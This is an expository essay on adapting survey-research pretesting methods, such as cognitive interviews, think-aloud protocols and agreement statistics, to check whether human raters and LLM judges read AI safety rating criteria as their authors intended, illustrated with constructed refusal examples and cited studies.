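# Pretesting AI safety rating tasks and LLM-judge prompts with methods from survey research

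## Rating instruments in safety evaluation and the origins of survey pretesting

A pretest is a trial of a questionnaire, or of any other task in which many people answer the same questions, before the main data collection begins. Researchers run it to find faults in the questions while they can still fix them. Survey organizations were pretesting by 1940. From the 1980s they added methods for finding questions that people answer without hesitation but understand differently than the writer intended, a fault that the early trials tended to miss.

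Safety evaluations of language models rely on similar questions. A developer who wants to know how often a model gives dangerous help collects many of its outputs, and people or another model judge whether each one is harmful. If they interpret "harmful" differently than the developer intended, the error affects the whole result. Survey pretesting methods can reveal this problem in advance. Few researchers have applied them to safety evaluations, so most of the evidence comes from surveys, and some from data annotation, the work of labeling texts or images to build and test software.

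### From a model output to a published rate

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports a typical headline number. The company tested the model with harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product places before the user's message), the model's "harmless response rate" was 94.67% (±0.73 percentage points).

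Each request yields an output. A criterion is the written rule for judging one output, in this case by whether the response facilitated the requested harm. A rater (a person) or an LLM judge (a language model prompted to do the same job) applies the criterion and labels the output, and the rate is the share of outputs labeled "harmless." Anthropic engages crowd workers for safety evaluation, among other tasks. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes models meant to work as LLM judges, classifying content against a written policy that the user supplies.

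A published rate of harmless outputs differs from the rate its author meant to measure by the share of outputs wrongly labeled harmless minus the share wrongly labeled harmful. Careless errors go in both directions and partly cancel, but a criterion that all raters interpret in the same unintended way shifts the labels in one direction. Suppose 30 of 1,000 outputs contain cautious advice about a dangerous practice. If the author wants these counted as harmful but every rater labels them harmless, the published rate is three percentage points too high. Rating 10,000 outputs of the same mix would not reduce the error.

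The example is close to a real one. Fable 5.1 scored almost two points below an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic traces most of the gap to requests about illegal substances. In one scenario, the model declined to name an injection dose but then gave specific details of how to make an injection safer. Anthropic grades this evaluation conservatively by design, and it flagged many such responses for their procedural detail, including many that actively discouraged drug use. A rater with only the one-line definition could defend the opposite label, because the user requested a dose and the model refused to give one. That rater would be misreading the criterion, which means applying it in a sense its author did not intend. Nobody can work out from the published rate how much the score would change under the more lenient reading.

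Developers also change their criteria on purpose. For a new set of conversations about influence operations, Anthropic now counts partial assistance toward a harmful outcome as harmful, even when the response does not complete the task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "safe completion rate," the share of responses and actions that the company's safety policies do not disallow. It cautions that readers should generally not compare this rate with scores in earlier cards, because policies, graders and datasets evolve. Such a rate always depends on both a rule and how someone interprets it.

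### A rating task as a survey question

A rating instrument is everything that elicits a rating: the instructions, criteria, examples, answer options, layout and, for a model, the prompt. It resembles a survey questionnaire in the ways that matter for pretesting. Many people receive the same words and choose from a fixed set of answers, and the analyst counts the answers as though everyone had responded to the same question.

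The differences affect how well the survey methods transfer. Survey respondents mostly report on their own lives and opinions, whereas a rater reports on a text that the researcher can also read. A respondent usually answers a question once, while a rater may apply one criterion to hundreds of outputs and gradually develop a private interpretation of it. Many surveys have an interviewer who can notice confusion, but a rater normally works alone at a screen. A rating task is therefore most like a self-administered questionnaire. Because people have to read and navigate such questionnaires on their own, Caspar, Peytcheva and colleagues (2016), in *Pretesting*, a chapter of guidance for surveys that span several countries, advise testing a draft in the same mode as the final survey. By extension, a pretest of a rating task should use the real rating screen, and a pretest of an LLM judge should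 use the full prompt.

Following the psychologist Roger Tourangeau, survey methodologists commonly divide answering a question into four stages: comprehension, retrieval, judgment and response. To answer "How many times did you see a doctor last year?", a respondent has to decide what counts as seeing a doctor (comprehension), recall the visits (retrieval), add them up or estimate the total (judgment), and match that total to one of the options, perhaps "3 to 5" (response).

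The same division works for a rater judging the injection answer by the criterion "mark unsafe if the response is harmful." What follows is extrapolated from surveys and is not a finding about raters.

The rater must comprehend both the criterion and the output. If the criterion is "harmful", the rater has to decide whether it covers advice that makes a dangerous act less dangerous, and whether it refers to what the user asked for or to anything the response contains.

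At the retrieval stage, the rater looks for the relevant passages in the output and recalls the definitions and examples from the guidelines, perhaps read an hour earlier, along with some knowledge of drugs and the labels they gave similar outputs that morning. A rater can understand a rule when reading it and still fail to recall it on item 140.

In the judgment step, the rater weighs what they have found. The text being rated refuses to give the dose and discourages use, but it also explains a procedure, and the rater has to decide whether that explanation outweighs the rest. In the response step, the rater fits that verdict to the available labels. If the only labels are "safe" and "unsafe", a rater who thinks "mostly fine, but too detailed" must pick one, and two raters with the same opinion may pick differently.

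The same wrong label can come from any of these stages, and each stage needs a different repair, so the label alone does not show how to fix the instrument. A clearer definition helps with comprehension, keeping the rule visible beside each output helps with retrieval, and a third answer option helps with response. Neither the visible rule nor the third option helps a rater who has misunderstood the word "harmful."

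The four stages describe how people remember and decide, and there is no reason to assume that a language model reaches a label by the same steps. For an LLM judge, they are at most a checklist of places where a prompt can fail. Retrieval differs most, because the prompt usually contains both the guidelines and the output to be rated, so the judge does not have to recall the guidelines from a training session.

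### From dress rehearsals to the cognitive laboratory

Pretesting is about as old as the modern sample survey, which dates from the mid-1930s. *Methods for Testing and Evaluating Survey Questions* (Presser, Couper and colleagues, 2004) dates the earliest references to pretesting in scholarly journals to 1940. According to one of those references, the Gallup and Roper polling organizations tried out their questions to avoid wording the public would not understand. For decades, the conventional pretest was a dress rehearsal in which interviewers received the training they would get for the real survey, completed a handful of interviews each, and then met to describe what had gone wrong. Researchers might also tally the answers to find questions with many refusals or "don't knows."

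Practitioners trusted this procedure. One leading expert wrote in 1983 that 12 to 25 cases usually reveal the major weaknesses of a questionnaire. Presser and colleagues grant that a few such interviews often reveal awkward wordings and missing answer options, but they found no scientific evidence that the procedure catches the major problems. It relies on problems being visible, but someone who misunderstands a question with fixed answers can simply pick one, and nothing looks odd to the interviewer or in the tally. Respondents usually did not know they were taking part in a test and rarely had to explain what they thought a question meant.

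In the mid-1960s, William Belson sent interviewers in London back to people who had answered a survey the day before, to go over seven of its questions. The interviewer read out the question and the person's answer, asked what the person had thought the question meant, and then asked them to reconstruct aloud how they had arrived at their answer. The interviewer also asked scripted follow-up questions to test Belson's suspicions about each item. At the end, the interviewer repeated the original question, and anyone whose answer had changed had to explain why. Six interviewers with two weeks of training recorded 265 of these "intensive" interviews, and four analysts coded the problems on the tapes.

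Belson's work had little influence on how survey organizations pretested, possibly because it took so much labor. Later research also exposed a weakness in his method, which assumed that people can accurately reconstruct their thinking from the previous day. Still, earlier researchers had asked no more than one or two scripted questions about interpretation, and Presser and colleagues count Belson as a pioneer of the cognitive interview. In a cognitive interview, someone receives a draft question or task and describes how they understood and answered it.

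Practice changed two decades later, through psychology. A conference on the cognitive aspects of survey methodology, whose report appeared in 1984, brought the two fields together. Afterwards Elizabeth Loftus, a psychologist who studies memory, analyzed how people answer survey questions about past events. She used the think-aloud technique that Herbert Simon and his colleagues had developed for research on problem solving. A National Science Foundation grant then supported more such research and the first "cognitive laboratory," which the US National Center for Health Statistics opened in 1985 to pretest questionnaires routinely. Other statistical agencies soon followed. US Census Bureau staff had already used a similar method before the 1980 census, when they watched people fill out forms and encouraged them to talk aloud while doing it, which is closer to a rating task than anything Belson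 tried.

Researchers developed or borrowed several other methods around the same time. In a cognitive interview, people think aloud or respond to probes, which are follow-up questions about how they understood or answered an item. In behavior coding, researchers systematically count observable signs of trouble, such as requests for clarification. Response latency is the time a person takes to answer, which computers made practical to measure in the 1990s. In a debriefing, respondents comment on the questions after answering them. A vignette is a constructed case, and a person's answer to it shows which reading of the question they applied. In a split-ballot experiment, researchers randomly assign people or items to different versions of an instrument and compare the results. Researchers also use statistical models to look for patterns in trial answers that point to a faulty item. In an expert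 review, specialists read the draft for faults, without any respondents. The older dress rehearsal continues as the pilot study, a small-scale run of the whole data collection.

### What annotation papers report about their instruments

Data annotation has its own form of pretest, in which a team labels a first batch, measures how often the raters agree, discusses the hard cases and revises the guidelines. Disclosures in published papers are the main source of evidence on how common this practice is and how much of the rating instrument readers get to see.

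For their audit *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025 in the main venues of natural language processing. The papers gave some account of where the raters came from for nine tasks in ten, but only 34.1% of tasks had guidelines that the audit counted as released, and 18.7% had any mention of training. The audit has no separate figure for pilot studies because it counts them as training. Reporting improved over the period, as the shares of tasks in the table show (the last row is calculated from the audit's raw counts).

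| Reported for the task | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Released guidelines | 20.1% | 39.8% |
| Rater training, including trial studies | 12.9% | 21.0% |
| A measure of agreement between raters | 34.5% | 42.0% |

Some of the tasks without an agreement measure had a single rater, so that there was nothing to compare.

The best figure on pilot studies is an older one, from *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023), which examined papers that introduced text datasets. Of the 298 that used human annotators, 22% mentioned a pilot study, 52% reported agreement, and 60% described the labeling scheme, showed the interface or published the guidelines. Only 10% mentioned refining the scheme or guidelines. Some teams may have run a pilot without reporting it, perhaps because, as Klie and colleagues acknowledge, they thought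 the step too ordinary to mention. However, the sample leans toward popular datasets from leading venues, and Klie and colleagues expect it to make the field's practices look better than they are.

The 60% and the later 34.1% do not show a decline, because the two studies counted different things. Even within the newer audit, the criterion was worded in two ways. Under the guide for human coders, guidelines behind a link counted if the link worked, while under the language model's prompt they counted even if the link might since have broken. The 34.1% is also itself a result of rating, and a fairly uncertain one. Two human coders gave the same answer for 66.2% of tasks on this category, compared with 79.2% across all categories, which Kunilovskaya and colleagues attribute mainly to vague descriptions in the papers.

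Neither study sampled developers' system cards, so applying their figures to safety evaluation is an extrapolation. The closest match in the newer audit is probably the tasks in which people judged a model's output. Throughout the period, those tasks were reported in less detail than tasks that built a dataset, and the reports more often lacked information on recruitment, pay, training and quality control.

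Agreement between raters, where papers report it, is weak evidence that they understood a criterion as intended, because it measures only whether they gave the same labels to the same items. Klie and colleagues treat this consistency as necessary but not sufficient for valid labels. In the injection case, for example, five raters who all pass the response as harmless agree perfectly, but all five are wrong by Anthropic's criterion.

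## What a misread criterion is, and how it differs from ambiguity and disagreement over values

A rater misreads a criterion only if its author had already settled on a meaning and the rater applies a different one. In a constructed example, the criterion is "mark unsafe if the response is harmful," and its author wants raters to judge only the response. Some raters judge the user's request too, so when a user asks how to poison a neighbor's dog and the model refuses, they mark the item unsafe. These raters may be careful and may share the author's view of poisoning, but they are answering a different question than the author intended.

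Authors often give raters a criterion before thinking through every case. Its wording is ambiguous when it leaves two or more readings open and none of them is wrong yet. To distinguish ambiguity from misreading, someone can ask the author before rating begins which reading they meant. If the author can answer, a rater who applies another reading has misread the criterion, even if vague wording invited the mistake. If the author can't answer, they have to choose a reading before anyone can misread the criterion.

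### The effect on a measured rate

Suppose the constructed evaluation has 1,000 items. In 100 of them the response is harmful, another 200 are safe refusals of harmful requests, and in the remaining 700 both the request and the response are harmless. The true rate of harmful responses is 10%. If 30% of single ratings misread the criterion and raters make no other mistakes, 60 of the 200 refusals receive the label "unsafe," and the measured rate is 16%. In general:

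measured rate = *h* + *m* × *s*

Here *h* is the share of harmful responses, *s* the share of safe refusals of harmful requests, and *m* the share of ratings based on a misreading. With 1,000 items, the usual 95% interval around the result runs from about 13.7% to 18.3%. With 10,000 items, it narrows to between 15.3% and 16.7%, which makes the wrong result look more certain without correcting it.

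The misreading also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose a safer model turns 50 of the 100 harmful responses into refusals. Its true rate is 5%, but raters now have 250 refusals to mislabel, and they measure 12.5%. The measured improvement is 3.5 points instead of five. If every rater misread the criterion, both models would score 30%, the share of harmful requests in the test set, regardless of how many they refused.

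A common safeguard is to collect three ratings per item and take the majority. If each rating misreads independently with probability *m*, the majority misreads with probability 3*m*² − 2*m*³. This lowers the misread share from 30% to 21.6%, but raises it from 60% to 64.8%. Voting helps only while misreaders are in the minority. The calculation assumes a fresh draw of raters for each item. If the same three people rate everything and *m* is 30%, there is a 21.6% chance that at least two of them misread, in which case the measured rate is 30%, and a 78.4% chance that the measured rate is exactly right.

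### Other causes of an unwanted label

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) treats such labels as a measurement problem. It reports a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams, nine of them also as managers. The interviews covered, among other things, "mismatches," where a rater gives an item a label that the researcher would not want.

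Harvey and colleagues distinguish five sources. Error means that the rater did not follow the instructions. Ambiguity means that the instructions contain too little information to determine the label, and "impossibility" means that the item itself does. Subjectivity means that the label depends on the rater's values or beliefs. Identity means that the wrong kind of rater did the work, for instance a language model where the researcher wanted human preferences. Eight of the ten interviewees described errors, seven ambiguity and nine subjectivity. The sample was small and chosen for variety, so these counts do not show how common each problem is.

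This scheme has no separate category for misreading. The interviewers defined an error as a label that did not match the stated guidelines, which covers both misunderstanding and inattention, and interviewees mostly attributed errors to fatigue or to shortcuts such as judging sentiment from keywords. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, also combine the two, under the name "operational failure." A pretest should separate them, because a tired rater will probably correct a wrong label on a second look, while a rater who has misread the criterion will repeat it. Removing that rater does not fix the text, which the next rater may misread in the same way.

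The table applies these distinctions to the constructed example. The remedy for misreading is an extrapolation, and the other remedies are adapted from the two papers' recommendations.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading | A rater marks a safe refusal unsafe because the request was harmful | Make the intended reading plain in the instrument, then check that raters apply it |
| Ambiguity | The author has not decided whether a partial refusal counts as harmful | Decide, and write the decision into the criterion |
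| Hard item | The response refers to an earlier message that the rater cannot see | Supply the context, offer a "cannot tell" option or drop the item |
| Carelessness | A rater clicks the wrong button late in a session | Give feedback, retrain or filter out careless ratings |
| Difference over values | Raters understand the rule but disagree about whether advice on safer drug use does harm | Decide whose judgment the rate should represent |

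The papers differ on the last row. Harvey and colleagues suggest better instructions for subjective tasks, while Oesterling and colleagues call for deliberation about how to include different perspectives. Better instructions can make labels more uniform by specifying whose standard raters should use, but someone still has to choose that standard.

Choosing the wrong remedy can also hurt the raters. Harvey and colleagues cite research on managers who treated every label with low agreement as an error and refused to pay large numbers of workers, which does not make an ambiguous task any clearer.

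Showing the same rater the same item again later is a partial check. A changed label suggests carelessness or a hard item, but raters who misread the criterion and raters who hold different values will both repeat their labels, so the check cannot tell them apart. Few teams try it. According to a count that Harvey and colleagues cite, 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics reported such a test. One interviewee did not know that anyone had done it.

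### Raters who judged the wrong target

Oesterling and colleagues found evidence in real safety ratings that some people make the mistake in the constructed example. They inferred each rater's working rule from that rater's labels, without asking the raters anything.

The researchers used language models to propose features that a text might contain, such as weaponry or ways of taking drugs, and an automatic procedure to mark which features each text contained. The features describe a text's content without judging whether it is harmful, so differences between raters should reflect how they weigh the same facts. The researchers then fitted a simple model to each rater's labels. In one version, the model is a list of rules of the form "unsafe if the text contains A and B, or C," and a text counts as safe if no rule applies. To compare two raters, the researchers listed the rules found in only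 one rater's model.

They tested the method on labels from five language models. On one dataset, the inferred models reproduced 71% to 83% of each language model's labels. In a check with a known answer, they instructed GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, and the inferred rules reflected the difference. They also had a language model edit unsafe texts to remove the features a rule relied on, and for most edited texts the rater's new label matched the prediction. Some edits were poor. One left instructions for a Molotov cocktail unchanged and added a note calling them fictional, and GPT-4o then labeled the text safe.

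For human ratings, Oesterling and colleagues used part of the collection described in *DICES Dataset* (2023), which Lora Aroyo and colleagues built to preserve disagreement. In that part, 123 people each rated 350 conversations in which users try to provoke a chatbot, and safety experts supplied reference labels. The task was to judge the chatbot's response. This time the list had 54 features, including separate ones for the user's behavior and the chatbot's, such as "model: changing the subject." Oesterling and colleagues inferred a set of rules for each rater and compared it with the rules inferred from the expert labels.

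Some raters systematically marked a conversation unsafe when the user behaved harmfully and the chatbot responded safely. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. Some raters also considered follow-up questions about a harmful topic unsafe because they could encourage the user to continue. The expert label is "safe" in the examples Oesterling and colleagues give of these patterns. They classify the first pattern as an operational failure and the other two as ambiguity in the policy.

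The paper does not report how many raters followed each pattern or estimate how common misreading is, so the 30% in the constructed example is still an assumption. The accuracy checks used labels from language models and the datasets' own reference labels, so it is unclear how well the rules describe an individual human rater. Oesterling and colleagues also acknowledge that the rules show what raters disagree about but not why. A rater who knows to rate only the response, but thinks a polite answer to an abusive user is harmful, could produce much the same rule as one who missed that instruction.

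### What raters of images wrote

Written comments come closer to revealing raters' reasons. In *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025), 637 people each rated about 50 AI-generated images from a set of 1,000 that included the prompts used to generate them. They scored how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought other people would find it, selected reasons, and could add a comment. They left 5,372 comments, on 16.8% of the ratings, though a third of the raters wrote none.

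Wang and colleagues conclude that raters evaluated the prompt as well as the image, despite instructions to prioritize the image. Many of the comments support only the milder conclusion that raters noticed the prompt. One rater wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is." That rater judged the two separately, so the rating may be what the researchers wanted. The researchers also asked for remarks on both the query and the image in the comment box, which gave raters a good reason to discuss the prompt.

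Other comments illustrate different causes. Some raters took distorted faces as a sign of harm. One thought a distortion indicated pain, and another called an image harmless apart from the man's slightly distorted face. The instructions did not mention image quality, so they were ambiguous on this point unless the researchers had an unstated rule. In 168 comments, raters expressed confusion, for example about what an image showed. It seems more likely that those items were hard to judge.

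The instructions asked raters to draw on their own values and experience, so a rater who reported personal disgust was following them. For one image whose prompt involved a racial slur, all the Black raters chose "safe" and all the other raters chose "unsafe," but neither group had misread the instructions.

The question about other people was less clear, because it did not specify which people. On a scale from 0 to 4, White raters gave average scores of 0.70 for harm to themselves and 1.04 for harm to others, while Black raters gave 1.09 and 1.23. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the groups had imagined different people or had different ideas of what the same people would find harmful, because they had only the comments and could not ask follow-up questions.

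### Cases on the boundary

When raters disagree about whether a chatbot may change the subject, it is difficult to tell whether the cause is a misreading, ambiguity or a difference over values. Oesterling and colleagues describe the rating task as one in which a deflection should count as safe, which would make an unsafe label a misreading. Yet they treat such labels as a sign of ambiguity, because the policy does not make clear whether deflecting is an adequate response, and they think the dissenting raters have a point. Elsewhere in the paper, they use deflection to illustrate a difference over values. When a user argued that the Earth is flat, the chatbot replied warmly and moved on to Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to consider this unsafe, and older raters were more likely to accept it.

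The same label can therefore have any of these causes, depending on whether the author had decided the question and whether the rater would still object after learning the answer. In principle, someone could explain the intended reading and ask for a new label. Raters who change their label had misread the criterion or filled a gap in it differently. A rater who understands the explanation and still considers the response harmful disagrees with the policy. Some people would change a label just to be agreeable, so this test would not reliably separate the causes.

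Deflection is even harder to label when the user needs help. Suppose a user mentions thoughts of suicide and the chatbot starts talking about the weather. The reply contains nothing dangerous, but failing to help may be harmful. The criterion "Mark unsafe if the response is harmful" does not specify whether an omission can be harmful. Until its author decides, two raters can give opposite labels without either of them misreading it.

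A rater who is asked to judge only the response can still use the request to understand it, and doing so is a correct reading of the criterion. One image in the study by Wang and colleagues came from the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping," and several raters pointed out that without the prompt people would take the paint for blood. Likewise, the reply "Yes, that would work" can be harmless or dangerous depending on the question. Raters misread the criterion when they count the harm in the request against the response. Telling them to ignore the user's message would prevent that error but lead them to misjudge responses like these.

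Reference labels can raise the same doubts. One of the items that Oesterling and colleagues list as dividing language models about evenly is a plain refusal to write about the private life of Madonna's Pilates trainer. The dataset's reference label for it is "unsafe," possibly because someone judged the request instead of the response. The researchers describe disagreement over such items as an operational failure by the models. But the prompt in their appendix asks only whether a text is safe or unsafe, without specifying that the response is what should be judged. The researchers had decided what they wanted judged but had not stated it in the prompt, so the prompt is what needs fixing.

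### A shared misreading in a model of label error

Statistical models offer another way to separate the causes of wrong labels. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt one from psychology and survey research. For rater *i* labeling item *j* on occasion *t*, the tendency to give the correct label is:

μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

The first term, μⱼ, is the item's true label. The item's difficulty, βⱼ, affects everyone who rates it. A rater's stable tendency, ρᵢ, includes expertise and bias, and σᵢⱼₜ is situational noise such as fatigue or distraction. A function then converts the sum into a probability. For tasks on which people can hold different but coherent views, Chew and colleagues add δᵢⱼ, the rater's own stable interpretation of the item.

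The model has no separate term for misreading. Which of its terms would pick up a misreading depends on how many raters share it and where the true label comes from. The rest of this paragraph is an inference from the model's structure. If a few raters judge the request as well as the response, they will err only on safe refusals of harmful requests. These raters will look somewhat error-prone (ρᵢ), and those items will look somewhat difficult (βⱼ). If the model includes the extra term (δᵢⱼ), the pattern will resemble a legitimate personal interpretation, which an analyst might want to preserve. It will hardly appear as situational noise, because it does not vary between occasions.

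If all the raters share the misreading, it can be missing from the estimated error, because analysts seldom know the true label and usually infer it from the ratings. In their demonstration, Chew and colleagues used the label that raters most often judged valid after reading the explanations given for it. If every rater marks safe refusals as unsafe, "unsafe" is treated as the true label and the estimated error is zero. If only a majority does so, the model counts the raters who read the criterion correctly as the ones in error. Comparing the ratings with an outside expert's labels would reveal the errors, but they would look like item difficulty, since all the raters would fail on the same items.

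In the demonstration, four people read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether one sentence followed from the other, so applying it to safety ratings is an extrapolation. Two months later, the same people judged their own and each other's explanations for the labels. When Chew and colleagues defined an error as a departure from the consensus, items varied more than raters (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30). When they defined it as an explanation that the rater later rejected, raters varied far more than items (1.19 and 0.05). Either definition can miss a misreading. A rater who still misunderstands the task after two months will approve the original label, and Chew and colleagues caution that raters may agree because they share a shortcut or learned from the same guidelines.

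### Why agreement cannot rule it out

Agreement statistics compare raters only with one another, so they have the same weakness. In the table, which extends the constructed example, raters make no mistakes apart from the misreading, and misreadings occur independently across ratings. Kappa is a common agreement statistic that subtracts the agreement expected by chance and equals 1 when raters agree perfectly.

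| Ratings that misread | Measured rate, single ratings | Measured rate, majority of three | Two raters agree | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.0% | 10.6% | 96.4% | 0.83 |
| 30% | 16.0% | 14.3% | 91.6% | 0.69 |
| 60% | 22.0% | 23.0% | 90.4% | 0.72 |
| 90% | 28.0% | 29.4% | 96.4% | 0.91 |
| 100% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 100% | 1.00 |

The true rate is 10% in every row. Two raters agree equally often whether 10% or 90% of ratings reflect the misreading, even though the error in the single-rating rate is nine times larger at 90%. Kappa is also higher at 90%, because a more even split between "safe" and "unsafe" lowers the agreement expected by chance. Low agreement would alert a team to a misreading that divides its raters, but not to one that nearly all of them share, which produces excellent agreement statistics.

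In *Garbage In, Garbage Out?*, Geiger, Yu and colleagues (2020) warned that this can happen when raters lack clear definitions and examples. They examined papers that classified Twitter posts. In 37 of these, several people labeled the same items, and 26 of the 37 reported how much the raters agreed. But of all 74 papers with new human labels, only 32 reported giving raters definitions or examples.

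Four of the ten people whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed said that high agreement among annotators does not imply correct labels, but teams often felt they needed high agreement for others to accept their data. This pressure can change what a team measures. One interviewee's team labeled trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. To increase agreement, it chose to label longer passages, although a remark about a woman's sex life that came up three times in a passage would then count only once.

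Comparing raters with reference labels is a stronger check, provided that the labels come from someone who knows what the criterion means and include the items that different readings would label differently. For example, a rater who judges the request as well as the response would get a perfect score on any reference set with no safe refusals of harmful requests.

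## Cognitive interviews with raters: thinking aloud and probing

A rater who marks a safe refusal "unsafe" may have judged the user's request along with the response, or judged only the response and found it too polite. The label doesn't show which, and the simplest way to find out is to ask the rater. In a 2007 review, the survey methodologists Paul Beatty and Gordon Willis defined cognitive interviewing as administering draft survey questions while collecting additional verbal information about the answers. Researchers use that information to judge the quality of the answers or to check whether a question produces the information its author intended.

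In a rating task, the criterion and its guidelines correspond to the draft survey question, and the label to the answer. Applying the survey findings below to raters is an extrapolation unless the text says otherwise. Cognitive interviews depend on respondents and raters being able to report how they reached their answers.

### What people can report about their own thinking

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) explain when such reports can be trusted. They assume that short-term memory holds the few things a person is attending to, perhaps four familiar items, and that long-term memory holds the rest. A report is likely to be accurate if it draws on something the person was attending to and if putting it into words requires no extra thinking.

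Mental arithmetic illustrates the first condition. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 holds intermediate results in mind, such as 315, and can say them aloud, while someone who adds 3 and 4 just knows the answer is 7 and has no steps to report. Similarly, recognizing a familiar thing can take less than a tenth of a second, and its intermediate stages never enter short-term memory. If a researcher asks about them anyway, people work out what they must have been thinking and may not notice that they are guessing.

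The second condition separates thinking aloud from explaining. *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (Ericsson and Simon, 1998) reviews experiments in which people who only voiced their thoughts went through the same sequence of thoughts as people who worked in silence. People who had to describe or explain their thinking often performed differently, and mostly better. Because many people expect to explain themselves, Ericsson and Simon recommend a warm-up, such as multiplying 24 by 36 aloud, in which participants just say thoughts like "carry the 2" as they occur.

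A rater who has to justify every label will probably apply the guidelines more carefully than one working through 300 items alone. An interview full of "why" questions could therefore miss misreadings that occur in the real work. Thinking aloud may also change how well raters perform. Conrad and Blair (2004), in *Aspects of data quality in cognitive interviews*, cite experiments in which it made people worse at a task, and one in which it also made them better. In a pretest, worse performance would make a sound question look faulty, and better performance would hide a real fault.

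Raters have difficulty reporting how they understand a word like "response" because the meaning comes to them immediately, as 7 does to someone adding 3 and 4. Presser and colleagues count the comprehension of terms among the tasks that do not satisfy Ericsson and Simon's conditions for verbal reports. This makes it harder to find misreadings through interviews. However, weighing an output takes longer than understanding a word, and what a rater says while doing it can indirectly reveal how they read the instructions. If a rater talks only about the user's wish to kill a dog, the interviewer learns something about what the rater thinks the task is, even though the rater could not describe how they understood the rule.

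Practice makes it harder for people to report their thinking, because the steps of a repeated task become automatic and stop passing through short-term memory. A rater will probably have more to say about item 5 than about item 140, but a private interpretation that builds up over many items will be visible only in the later ones. It would therefore make sense to interview some raters at the start and others after a long session. The conditions concern human memory, so they give no reason to trust a language model's account of its own label.

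### Timing and types of probe

People can voice their thoughts while answering, in a concurrent think-aloud, or report them afterwards, in a retrospective one. If they report immediately after a short task, some of the thoughts are still in short-term memory, which helps them retrieve the others. Later reports depend on long-term memory, where similar episodes interfere with one another. This is a particular problem for raters, because their items may all be refusals of dangerous requests. A question at the end of the session, such as "How did you decide what was harmful?", invites a general theory, and raters may describe how they think one ought to decide instead of how they did.

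*Cognitive Interviewing 101* (QRCA Views, 2026), a guide for practitioners, recommends that when the material is nearly final, interviewers save their questions for the end of a section or web page to preserve the natural flow. It also notes that many interviews combine several techniques. For rating tasks, a reasonable compromise is to let raters think aloud without interruption and ask them questions right after each label.

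Interviewers can write their probes in advance or improvise them. A scripted probe can be general, such as asking raters to restate the question in their own words, or it can focus on a particular term. Scripts make interviews comparable, and a colleague can check them for leading wording. Improvised probes let an interviewer follow up on an unexpected interpretation, but their quality depends on the interviewer's skill.

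The Three-Step Test-Interview puts these techniques in a fixed order. Hak, van der Veer and Jansen (2008), in *The Three-Step Test-Interview (TSTI)*, designed it for questionnaires that people fill out on their own, which makes it a close match for a rating screen. First, the interviewer watches the person fill out the questionnaire and think aloud. Second, the interviewer asks follow-up questions, only to fill gaps in those observations. Third, in a debriefing, the interviewer asks about the person's opinions and experiences. This order completes the record of how the person answered before the interviewer's questions can influence it.

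Hak and colleagues tried the method in three pilot studies. In one, they tested Dutch and Norwegian versions of a 20-item scale of attitudes to illegal immigrants and found problems caused by people using different strategies to answer. Another followed people for two years as they repeatedly rated their own quality of life, and documented "response shift," a change in the standard that people apply to themselves. Raters' idea of "harmful" may drift in a similar way over a long project. The *Manual for the Three-Step Test-Interview (TSTI)* advises recruiting from the population that will answer the real questionnaire. By extension, a team that plans to use crowd workers should interview crowd workers, since colleagues may already know what the criterion means.

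### An interview about one item

The following interview is made up. The criterion is "mark unsafe if the response is harmful," and its author has decided that raters should judge only the response. The interviewer sits beside a rater at the real rating screen and asks her to say her thoughts aloud without explaining them.

In the first item, a user asks how to poison a neighbor's dog, and the model refuses. The rater reads it and murmurs that this is horrible, that somebody wants to kill a dog, and that the model said no. She clicks "unsafe." The interviewer has said nothing so far, and would have said only "keep talking" if she had stopped.

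Next, the interviewer asks her to put the rule into her own words. "If it's harmful, mark it unsafe," she says. She has nearly repeated the original wording, and "it" could refer to the response or to the whole conversation. People can paraphrase a rule correctly and still apply it in an unintended sense, so the interviewer still doesn't know how she applies this one.

The interviewer then asks, "When you chose that label, what were you judging?" She answers, "The conversation, I guess. What he was asking for." This answer reveals the misreading. She might have made it up on the spot, so it would be weaker evidence on its own, but it fits what she murmured before the interviewer had asked her anything.

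Finally, the interviewer shows her a borderline case. The user makes the same request, and the model refuses but adds a warning that a common garden product is dangerous to dogs. She marks it unsafe and explains that the man still wants to hurt the dog, but she does not mention the garden product. A rater with the intended reading would probably hesitate over the warning, because it could protect the dog or suggest a way to hurt it. If the author has not decided whether such a warning counts as harmful, that hesitation points to an ambiguity in the criterion.

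Other raters might also label the plain refusal "unsafe" but explain their choice differently. The table shows some made-up explanations and what each suggests.

| What the rater says about the plain refusal | Likely cause of the label |
|---|---|
| "He wants to kill a dog, so the conversation is harmful." | Misreading |
| "I wasn't sure if 'response' meant the reply or the whole chat. I went with the chat." | Misreading that the wording invites |
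| "I only judged the reply, and a refusal that polite makes cruelty seem normal." | Difference over values |
| "The reply is cut off, so I can't tell what comes after the refusal." | Hard item |
| "Oh. I meant to click 'safe.'" | Carelessness |

Labels alone cannot identify the third rater, and neither can rules inferred from labels, like those of Oesterling and colleagues. An interviewer can ask for the reason behind a label, although a rater who realizes that they missed an instruction may prefer to say they chose it on principle.

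### How a probe can create a problem

If the interviewer had instead asked, "Were you also thinking about what the user wanted?", a rater who judged only the response could truthfully have said "yes", because they had read the request too. The interviewer might then have wrongly recorded a misreading.

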